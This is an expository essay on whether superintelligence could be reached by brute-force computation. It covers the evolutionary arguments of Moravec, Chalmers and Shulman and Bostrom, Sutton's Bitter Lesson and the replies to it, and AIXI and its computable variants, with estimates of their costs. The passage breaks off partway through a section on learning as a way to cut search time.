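# Brute-force routes to superintelligence: simulated evolution, AIXI and very large reinforcement learning runs

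## What the brute-force argument claims

A brute-force route to superintelligence is a way of building extremely capable AI that relies mainly on the amount of computation used, and only slightly on understanding how intelligence works. Writers on the subject usually mean one of three procedures. The first is to rerun evolution inside computers by breeding programs or simulated creatures over many generations. The second is to approximate AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The third is to train a system by trial and error at enormous scale.

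If an argument of this kind succeeds, superintelligence needs no further scientific insight, and its date depends on the price of hardware. Forecasters have therefore used such arguments mostly to set an upper bound on how long superintelligence will take. Clever engineers may build it sooner, but brute force would work once enough computation is affordable.

### Terms

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses, or the hardware that performs them. The total is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when Shulman and Bostrom (2012) wrote *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the machine would perform roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Many older papers write "FLOPS" for the rate, and a reader who mistakes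 it for a total will underestimate a year-long run by a factor of thirty million.

Search means going through candidates (moves, designs, whole programs) and keeping those that do well on a test. In evolutionary search, the test is the fitness function, which determines which candidates survive and reproduce. Evaluating this function is typically the part of the search that takes the most computation. Shulman and Bostrom point out that scoring a candidate for intelligence probably requires simulating its brain as it develops, learns and thinks. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, usually in a game or simulator, and actions followed by reward become more likely. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of humans, across nearly all cognitive tasks.

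### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A simple, general procedure finds general intelligence if it gets enough compute.
2. People can estimate how much is enough.
3. That amount will become affordable.
4. The same procedure continued further, or its product run faster and in many copies, goes beyond human level to superintelligence.

Writing before the deep-learning boom, the philosopher David Chalmers judged in *The Singularity* (2010) that the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI was software, not hardware, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Brute force is attractive because it would turn that software problem into a hardware problem, in which researchers need only enough computing power to run a search that finds the algorithm for them.

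The amount of computation the search needs depends on how brute-force it is, which is a matter of degree. At one extreme is plain enumeration, which means writing out every program of a given length and testing each one. There are 2^n possible programs of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the work. Evolution cannot have worked this way, because a stretch of DNA only 100 letters long has 4^100, or about 10^60, possible sequences. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth.

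Mutation and selection need far fewer trials than this because they keep partial successes. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the saving in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). When a designer builds in stages, effort rises exponentially with the size of each stage but only linearly with the number of stages, plus a small term for overall planning. With sixty yes-or-no design choices, trying every combination takes 2^60 trials, about 10^18. Ten stages of six choices take ten times 2^6, or 640, and planning how the stages fit together might add another 2^10, about a thousand. This works only if each stage is useful by itself, so that the test can separate good parts from bad ones before the whole exists.

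Most modern machine learning is also guided by gradients. A gradient is a calculated slope that shows, for every adjustable number in a neural network at once, which way to nudge it to raise the score. Large reinforcement learning runs use trial and error to discover which actions raise the score, and gradients to adjust the network to favor them.

The less a search procedure assumes about where good candidates lie, the easier it is to be sure that it would eventually find one, but the more compute it needs. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that naively giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually all non-toy domains, including chess. Breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions and learned shortcuts. So a defender of the argument has to use the same procedure in all four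 premises, and cannot combine the certainty of exhaustive search with the lower compute needs of guided search.

### What backs the first premise

A theorem supports the first premise for AIXI. As Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, describe it, no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Other agents can still beat AIXI in particular environments. AIXI is also uncomputable. Some algorithms approximate it and improve with more compute, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains. Of the brute-force routes, AIXI therefore has the strongest support for the first premise but looks the least practical given the resources it needs.

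Evolution, a physical process with no foresight, produced human brains on one planet in a few billion years. This shows that a finite amount of search can be enough to produce human intelligence, but it doesn't show how much luck was involved.

Reinforcement learning has succeeded in limited domains. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human openings or strategy. A 2026 Econlib review of the scaling debate calls its victory over systems built on expert knowledge a clean natural experiment. David Silver, known for his work on reinforcement learning at DeepMind, has argued that the method is the only way to AI that surpasses human knowledge, according to Fortune (2026). His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to act on that view. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes a "superlearner"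 that would use no pretraining on human-made data and no imitation, and could rediscover language, science and mathematics from its own experience. Success at board games is weak evidence that this ambition is achievable. Go has fixed rules, a perfect simulator that takes little compute, and a clear winner at the end of every game, and most of what people use intelligence for has none of these.

### The argument from evolution

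Moravec's essay, first written in 1976, is an early statement of the evolutionary case. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and imaging eyes independently of vertebrates, and birds manage difficult kinds of learning with brain regions that mammals lack. Moravec concluded that intelligence is easier to construct than people assume, and more generally that if something evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. Birds, bats and insects had shown in the same way that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Moravec wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," and thought that engineers lacked the computing power for intelligence. He put computers at about a millionth of the speed they needed and thought that electronics could close the gap in ten years.

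John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, read a version of the paper and doubted its conclusions. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he called Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He also argued that if speed were all that was missing, a slow demonstration should already have been possible. By Moravec's own figures, fully processing one picture should take about 160,000 seconds (roughly two days), and Moravec had already used several times that much machine time.

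This is a good objection to the claim that people already had the algorithm and only needed to run it faster. It is weaker against the claim that a search with enough compute could find the algorithm, because a search has to run very many candidates and would never finish on a computer a million times too slow. But the second claim depends on having a search procedure that works, and Moravec's essay did not supply one.

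Moravec's later work relied on the pace of hardware instead. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) calculated that the memory of large computers grew about as much each decade as the largest nervous systems had grown every hundred million years, and that engineers were therefore repeating evolution ten million times faster. Moravec conceded that the comparison matches bits to neurons arbitrarily, and it measures capacity, not ability. The economist Robin Hanson had already raised the underlying problem in a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), arguing that if a field of AI is short of knowledge, there is no particular reason to expect its abilities to track available computing power.

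The simplest version of the argument, from Chalmers, has two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI within centuries. The conclusion is that they will, barring disasters or a decision to stop. The second premise rests on the idea that people have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked. Chalmers added to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who thinks it needed extraordinary luck must explicitly reject the first premise.

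Shulman and Bostrom separated two different reasons for optimism that are conflated in that middle step. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success is a sign that the problem is not very hard, so engineers should be able to solve it by whatever method they like. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers would repeat the search itself with genetic algorithms, programs that copy and vary candidate solutions and keep the fitter ones.

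| Step | Problem difficulty | Evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Evolution produced human intelligence. | Evolution produced human intelligence. |
| Inference from it | Producing human intelligence was therefore "non-hard" for evolution. | Producing human intelligence was therefore "non-hard" for evolution. |
| Bridge to machines | What was non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the relevant work of natural selection. |
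| Timing | Engineers will probably solve, before too long, a problem that is not extremely difficult. | The bridge already includes the timing. |
| Conclusion | Engineers will before long produce human-level machine intelligence. | Genetic algorithms will before long match some of evolution's results, human-level intelligence included. |

Shulman and Bostrom explain "non-hard" by contrasting two possible worlds. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so most planets with life evolve such brains. In the other, only one planet with life in 10^1000 does. Observers in either world would find that evolution had produced them. Because of this selection effect, the fact that intelligence evolved here does not alone show that it evolves easily, which is an equal problem for both arguments.

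The bridges fail in different ways. Confidence that engineers can do whatever was non-hard for evolution is a belief about engineers, so its support has to come from outside biology. Shulman and Bostrom add that if this confidence is strong enough, the evolutionary premises are unnecessary, because such engineers could also solve problems that were extremely hard for blind evolution. The bridge for evolutionary algorithms is a claim about quantities, so it is easier to test. On their figures, a straightforward rerun of evolution would stay out of reach even after another century of Moore's law (the long-running exponential growth in computing power), so the argument depends on how much computation a better-designed search would save.

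Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms is a brute-force argument in the strict sense. Its "non-hard" inference serves as premise 1, and its claim about fast computers combines premises 2 and 3. Both versions argue only for human-level intelligence.

### The argument from AI's own history

Evolution is a single example, but the history of AI provides more. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over seventy years general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin (Sutton, 2019). Deep search defeated the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained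 knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if the computation available to them were fixed, which would make built-in knowledge one of the few ways to improve performance. Over a slightly longer period, computation gets far cheaper, and the methods that can use more of it outperform the others. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

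General methods have repeatedly beaten hand-built systems, mostly within one domain at a time. Premise 1 also requires that some finite amount of compute be enough for a general method to reach general intelligence, and these wins do not establish that.

It is also disputed whether computation won out over human ingenuity. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days. *A Better Lesson* pointed out that image-labelling networks owe their success to convolution, a structure that humans designed so that the network would not have to learn for itself that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also chose the architectures and labelled the training sets. In Brooks's view, human ingenuity had moved elsewhere and Sutton had stopped counting it. Sutton's essay partly concedes the point, since it lists convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" among the things that modern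 vision networks still use. Brooks also worried that Moore's law was running out, but that concern has held up less well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades.

Later evidence is mixed. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) recounts how the chess engine Stockfish decisively beat Leela, a rival that had learned from self-play at huge scale. Stockfish's makers had added a neural network to their conventional search program, and that network was hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best. Stockfish still relies on search, so its win counts more against ever larger networks than against computation. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports something closer to Sutton's pattern in language models. The researchers needed a hand-designed reward to get well-structured answers and self-checking from a model with 104 billion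 parameters (adjustable numbers), but a model with a trillion parameters developed both habits without it.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh in which other built-in knowledge stayed useful: in networks that predict forces between atoms, designs that respect physical symmetries kept their advantage as scale grew. The two results are compatible, since hints about how to think may become redundant with scale while true facts about a problem's structure keep saving compute. The thesis *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) takes a similar middle position, arguing that scale is necessary but does not by itself explain recent progress.

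Large language models are an awkward case for the brute-force argument. People often cite Sutton's essay to justify building them, but in a 2025 interview (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*) Sutton called them both a way of using massive computation and "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to supersede them. If a system's success depended on text, architecture or rewards that people supplied, compute alone did not produce it, so it is weaker evidence for premise 1.

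Slow feedback can also limit a learner's experience, and more hardware does not fix that. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, note that most of AI's historic successes had nearly instant feedback, as games do, whereas a trial in science or the physical world may take hours or weeks. In their own test, on writing code for graphics chips, methods with built-in expert constraints beat purely data-driven ones. One programming task is weak evidence for a general law, but the arithmetic behind the concern is sound. A learner that needs a million consecutive one-hour trials needs more than a century, however much compute it has. Simulation is the obvious way to speed up trials, but Sutton now holds that the world is massively more complex than any simulator, a view that Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* calls the "big world hypothesis".

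### From human level to superintelligence

Premise 4 needs separate support, because evolution has produced nothing above human level. A perfect rerun would deliver a human-level mind and stop there.

Brute-force methods need not stop at human-level intelligence. Natural selection favours intelligence only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and Shulman and Bostrom list reasons why they often don't: brains use energy, they slow maturation, and in a deadly environment an animal may die before it benefits from learning. An engineer could choose a fitness function that rewards reasoning directly and keep the simulation running. Moravec's flight analogy supports the same conclusion, since aircraft far surpassed birds within a few decades. The other two routes also support it. AIXI by definition achieves the highest possible score on the intelligence measure built on it, and AlphaZero surpassed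 human players, though only in board games.

Chalmers turned this into an argument about "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, AI above human level follows soon after. This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, so the argument depends on whether the method that succeeds will be extendible. Chalmers thinks that artificial evolution and machine learning probably qualify, but that copying a human brain neuron by neuron does not, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent. An opponent can answer that humans are at a local peak, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. Chalmers finds this implausible but does not claim to refute it.

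A different defence of premise 4 leaves the search alone and exploits its product. Genewein and colleagues list the advantages of digital minds over biological ones:

- faster input and output;
- faster internal processing;
- larger working memory and better memorisation;
- the ability to move between computers;
- exact copying, memories included;
- direct sharing of experience between copies.

All of these grow as compute gets cheaper. The report conservatively estimates that effective compute (hardware multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, one running instance would become ten billion in a decade.

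On the evolutionary route, running a copy of the evolved system would take little compute compared with the search. Moravec estimated that emulating a human brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second, or about 10^23 over thirty years. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra puts the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history at roughly 10^41 FLOP. If an instruction counts as one operation and the evolved system needs no more compute than a brain, the compute needed for the search would also be enough to run about 10^18 thirty-year lives.

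These advantages still do not establish the premise. Nearly all of them concern quantity, such as more thoughts per second, more workers or more memory. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that running more instances of a system does not make any one of them smarter. Together, though, the instances might form an organisation that is smarter than its members. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. Thirty thousand human-level copies running at ten times human speed would work as many hours in one year as thirty thousand such experts would in ten. The list of advantages does not settle whether the copies would do better work, because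 that depends on how problems can be divided and how groups coordinate.

Returns may also diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks research usually follows a similar pattern. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) cites a finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that only huge increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. Thorstad points out that even if machines have many cognitive advantages, one can still expect good ideas to get harder for them to find.

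Thorstad mainly argues against a stronger claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Premise 4 gives no timescale, so it could be true even if progress is slow. But someone who defends it by citing how fast AI can run and how many copies can be made has to show that the extra work improves results faster than the problems get harder. That is easiest to believe in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work immediately. It is much less clear in fields where each result depends on a physical experiment, because adding more minds doesn't make the experiment run faster.

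## AIXI and the cost of searching every program

The theorem behind AIXI is about an agent with unlimited computation. All known ways to adapt that agent to a finite computer while keeping a general guarantee need impossible amounts of compute.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts by assuming unlimited computation. Perfect chess would then be trivial, because a program could follow every line of play to its end. Driving a car or surviving in nature would still be difficult, because nobody has stated those problems precisely enough for a program to solve them. Hutter proposes AIXI as a way to state them.

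### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, an agent outputs an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number, and the agent's task is to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of m cycles. In chess, the actions are moves, the observations are the opponent's replies, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 in every other cycle.

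An agent with a correct model of how its environment responds to each action could calculate what to do. AIXI starts without such a model, so it treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the environment. Each program is a string of bits that runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can execute any program. The program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. The main assumption is that the real environment is computable, meaning that some program could generate its behaviour, using random numbers if necessary.

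These hypotheses need starting probabilities. Solomonoff's universal prior gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight. The length of the shortest program that produces something is its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity because a tiny program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no much shorter program will reproduce it. The prior therefore favours simple explanations, in line with Occam's razor, but still gives complicated ones some weight.

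AIXI then learns by dropping, after each cycle, the programs whose output disagrees with what happened and rescaling the weights of the others, as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a light has switched between on and off for twenty cycles. A 20-bit program might keep it switching forever, and a 30-bit program might make it stop after the twentieth cycle. Both fit the evidence so far, but the shorter program has about a thousand (2^10) times the weight, so AIXI expects the switching to continue. If the light stops switching, AIXI drops the 20-bit program.

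Finally, AIXI plans. For each action it could take now, it considers every percept that might follow, then the best next action after each of those percepts, and so on to the end of its lifetime. The whole agent fits in one formula for the action a_k in cycle k, where e_k stands for the percept and r_k for the reward it contains:

```
a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_{q: q(a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))
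```

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long.
- The sum in front of it adds the weights of all programs that would answer the actions a_1 to a_m with the percepts e_1 to e_m. Those sequences include everything that has already happened, so a program that contradicts experience adds nothing.
- (r_k + … + r_m) is the total reward from now until the end in one possible future.
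- Each Σ over a percept averages over what the environment might do, and each max picks the agent's best response to it.
- argmax returns the action that begins the best plan.

The formula has no separate term for curiosity. Genewein and colleagues explain that an action likely to reveal something useful already leads to higher expected reward later, so AIXI explores when doing so increases its total expected reward and stops once it is sufficiently certain.

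Planning alone takes a great deal of computation. With ten possible actions and ten possible percepts in each cycle, the next twenty cycles can unfold in 100^20, or 10^40, ways, and the formula checks each one against every program.

### What the theorem guarantees

AIXI is optimal almost by definition, in the sense that it has the highest expected reward on average. It picks the actions that maximise expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with each environment weighted by the universal prior.

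No agent could guarantee the best result in each environment separately. In one possible world, an agent that presses the left button first is rewarded forever, and an agent that presses the right button first is never rewarded. In another, the buttons are reversed. Whichever button an agent presses first, it gets no reward in one of the two worlds. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also cites a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI does not approach the best possible performance in every computable environment, even in the long run.

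The theory provides much stronger guarantees for pure prediction, where the agent's actions change nothing. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The method therefore needs very little data, but the bound doesn't limit how many operations each prediction takes.

Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it is fairer to compare it with a neural network plus its training procedure, not with a trained network. Given the same training data, AIXI must eventually overtake any more specialised system as the set of tests grows broader.

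Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this average into a measure of intelligence. According to Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, the starting point was a survey of some seventy informal definitions, which Legg and Hutter condensed into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, the score of an agent π is

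```
Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)
```

where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Since AIXI has the highest score by definition, the statement that it is the most intelligent possible agent is only as convincing as that definition.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to give simple environments more weight. Another option is to count only the tasks that people care about. Genewein and colleagues argue that excluding all other tasks would void many of AIXI's guarantees, while giving them less weight would preserve more of the guarantees. Either way, someone has to decide which tasks matter, and the theory was attractive because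 it avoided such choices.

A more serious limitation for the brute-force argument is that the measure ignores how much computing time and memory an agent needs. Legg and Hutter considered adding limits on either to the definition and called them "either superfluous, or wrong". Leike and Hutter show that a giant lookup table of AIXI's actions over a long enough period can score as close to the maximum as one likes, so a machine that nobody could build can still get a very high score.

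### Why no computer can run AIXI

The weight of a possible future depends on which programs would produce it. The only general way to find those programs is to run every candidate, but some run forever without giving an answer, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can identify all of the endless ones in advance. A computer can still approximate the weight by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that gives the right output. The total rises towards the true value, but there is no general way to calculate how much is still missing.

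There are degrees of uncomputability, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, worked out how uncomputable AIXI is. They asked whether the agent is at least limit computable, meaning that some procedure can give a provisional answer at any time and eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has. They argue that an ideal that fails this test would be useless as a guide to practical research.

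AIXI in its usual form is not limit computable. Two actions may have exactly the same value, and although either would then be fine, the tie is hard to detect. With an infinite lifetime, the usual definition of value also counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing percepts, which makes value even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter solve both problems by changing the definition of value and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. The resulting near-optimal agent is limit computable.

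That result gives some support to the first premise of the brute-force argument, because there is now a definite procedure that approaches AIXI as it runs. It doesn't support the second premise, because no one can calculate beforehand the finite amount of computation the procedure needs to reach AIXI.

### Levin search

Leonid Levin, a founder of complexity theory, found a way to search all programs with a known limit on how long the search takes. It works on problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Hutter (2002) describes the method in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the time, and checks whatever they output. A simple variant gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining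 step, and so on, so the running order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

If some ℓ-bit program would find and check the solution in T steps, Levin search needs at most about 2^ℓ × T steps. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the length of the program, not the size of the problem. As problems grow, the running time of Levin search therefore grows no faster than that of the best program, even though no one has to identify that program in advance.

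The factor is still enormous for all but the shortest programs. If the best program is 40 bits (five bytes) long and takes one second to run, the bound is 2^40 seconds, or about 35,000 years.

Levin search also cannot handle reinforcement learning directly, as Hutter points out. It needs a quick way to check each candidate solution, such as multiplying two factors to see whether they are right, and there is no comparable check that an action is the best one for the rest of an agent's life.

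### AIXItl and the factor 2^l

AIXItl replaces the quick check with mathematical proof. It considers only programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps per decision, and it requires each program to output two things: an action, and an estimate of the reward to come. It then works as follows:

1. Write out every string of a chosen length, l_P bits, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its expected reward.
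2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for up to t steps each. Treat a program that runs out of time as having estimated zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

The first two steps happen once and take on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) operations. After that, each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, because there are about 2^l programs to run. AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the same limits on length and time, by a measure of intelligence that compares provable estimates.

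AIXItl can match a program only if a short enough proof exists that the program's estimates are never too high. This excludes programs that act brilliantly but lack such a proof, and people and neural networks do not normally supply one. AIXItl may also switch programs between cycles, so a good program must be able to continue a plan that another program began. In principle, provable programs can come as close to AIXI as one likes, but they may be far longer and slower than a brilliant program without a proof.

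Even without these difficulties, the factor 2^l rules the method out. If l is 100 bits, or less than 13 bytes, 2^l is about 10^30 and each decision takes about 10^30 × t steps. If t is a million and each step counts as one operation, Japan's K computer would need about three trillion years for one decision. At 136 bits, or 17 bytes, the factor is about 10^41, the number of FLOP in Cotra's estimate for evolution.

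With l = 400 bits, or 50 bytes, the factor is about 10^120. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd (2002) calculated from the laws of physics and the age of the universe that this is the most operations the universe can have performed in its history. A search through all 50-byte programs would need that many operations for its first decision, even if every program finished in a single step.

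A defender can answer that the program only has to be a good learner, which might be short because it would pick up the rest of what an intelligent agent knows from experience. But it would have to be extraordinarily short to be found by trying every program. A page of plain text is about 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits, and there are about 2^16,000, or 10^4,800, possible programs of that length. If a better programming language could fit the same learner into a tenth of the space, there would still be about 10^480 programs to try. The one-off search through proofs would be larger still, because a proof about a program normally has to include the program as well as the argument about it.

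Waiting for better hardware doesn't help much either. Even if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, AIXItl could lengthen its programs by only about 3.3 bits a year and would need ninety years to get from 100 bits to 400. Genewein and colleagues describe this pattern, in which compute has to grow very rapidly for linear gains. Program length is not the same as intelligence, and one extra bit could admit a much better program, but no one has shown that AIXItl could feasibly find the useful programs.

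*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) describes a family of agents without AIXItl's limit on program length. These agents are more general, but they have even more programs to search, and there were already too many. Practical descendants of AIXI instead narrow the set of hypotheses and sample possible futures, or train a neural network to predict, so they lose the guarantee over all programs.

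### The fastest algorithm for every problem

Hutter's 2002 paper describes a single algorithm, M, that appears at first to remove the factor. For any well-defined problem, M takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves it. M spends 10% of its time searching all possible proofs for one that shows that some program solves the problem within a certain time. It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the problem at hand, and the remaining 80% running whichever program currently has the shortest limit.

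Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and a known faster one takes about n^2.81. Nobody knew whether any method could do it in about n² log n steps. If such a method exists and has a proof, M already runs within a factor of five of its speed on large enough tables, even though no human has discovered the method.

M's full running time has three parts:

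```
5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time(t_p(x)) + c_p
```

The first part is five times the proven time limit of the best program p on the problem x. The second is the time needed to calculate that limit, multiplied by a constant. The third, c_p, is the time M spends finding the proof, which grows exponentially with the proof's length. For a proof of L bits, c_p is roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², up to a further constant factor. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, that is about 10^309 steps. M spends this time once for each program it has to discover, and the amount does not depend on the size of the problem. Mathematicians who study only the growth of running times can therefore ignore it, but it still matters to anyone waiting for an answer.

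Hutter admits that the bounds on these constants are "tremendous". Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group Hutter was working in at the time, writes in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense within this universe, and that one may view both Levin's and Hutter's methods as "academic exercises". Hutter also says that the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems, which include much of what people use intelligence for.

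### The choice of universal machine

The objections so far concern the computation required, but another concerns the theorem itself. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a text depends on the language. For Kolmogorov complexity this hardly matters in theory, because any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed interpreter program. Changing the machine changes every complexity by at most the length of the interpreter, and the number of mistakes in Solomonoff's predictions by at most a constant.

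Leike and Hutter proved that nothing similar holds for AIXI. Their main example is a "dogmatic prior", a universal prior that they can construct for any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. It puts most of its weight on a world that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever ("hell") after the first deviation.

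Suppose the prior puts 99% of the weight on the world with the threat and 1% on the usual mixture. Breaking the policy earns no reward in the first and at most 1 in the second, so its expected reward is at most 0.01. The agent obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. It never corrects its mistake, because the two worlds look identical to an agent that never deviates.

If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will follow it and do worse than random guessing. The same technique shows that the Legg-Hutter score depends on the choice of machine. With some machines AIXI scores close to the minimum, and with others the policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that these results undermine all existing optimality properties of AIXI, and that it is a relative theory of intelligence. Hutter had written in 2003 that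 there were strong arguments that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

A critic could object that nobody would choose such a perverse machine. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but they could not find a satisfactory definition of "natural". One proposal is to accept only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short interpreter, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem. The proposal also might not exclude every bad machine, since the interpreter for a dogmatic machine mainly has to describe the policy, and "do nothing" has a short description. The proof shows that bad machines exist, but it gives no reason to think that an ordinary programming language would be one of them.

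A second reply is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. An agent called BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best available from its current situation, whichever machine supplies the prior. But exploring requires it to take actions that it already expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because the best performance available inside the trap is poor and easy to achieve.

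Genewein and colleagues suggest that data may solve the problem in practice, and that developers should train an approximate universal predictor on as much material from interesting sources as they can collect. That may well work, but a system that needs a lot of selected data to form sensible expectations no longer relies on computation alone.

The choice of machine also affects estimates of computing time. If one programming language needs an extra 100 bits to express a good agent, AIXItl takes about 10^30 times as long with that language. In the theory this difference is only a constant, but it could make a feasible search impossible.

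### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains itself or another AIXI agent. AIXItl has a similar problem because it limits the programs it considers to t steps per decision but takes far more than t steps itself.

Real agents are part of the world and depend on it. A robot can work perfectly until its battery runs out, and then it can no longer learn that batteries need charging. An agent that cannot represent its own hardware as part of the environment has no general way to foresee this failure. Predicting other agents is a further problem, because the agent has to take into account that they are predicting it.

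*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to deal with both problems. The agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent, so it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Its predictions can become accurate only if the true universe is among the hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this with "reflective oracles", idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. Agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of one another.

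The change also affects how the agents behave. Suppose two identical copies of an agent must each decide whether to cooperate, and each would gain by defecting whatever the other did. Classical game theory recommends defection. An embedded agent cooperates because it treats its own choice as evidence that its copy will choose the same.

This is a good answer to the objection that the theory of universal agents leaves out the agent itself. But it doesn't make such an agent easier to build, because the extended agent still starts from a prior over all computable universes, so the computational burden of searching them remains.

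### Learning as a way to cut search time

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) offers a theory of how real problem-solvers avoid trying every program. It starts from the Levin search bound, which says that a universal solver takes at most 2^ℓ times as long as the best specialised program, where ℓ is the length of that program. The theory covers tasks with a reliable checker, such as proving theorems or writing code that has to pass tests. A solver can reach perfect accuracy on these tasks without having learned anything, by trying candidates until one passes, so the benefit of learning is that the solver finds a solution faster.

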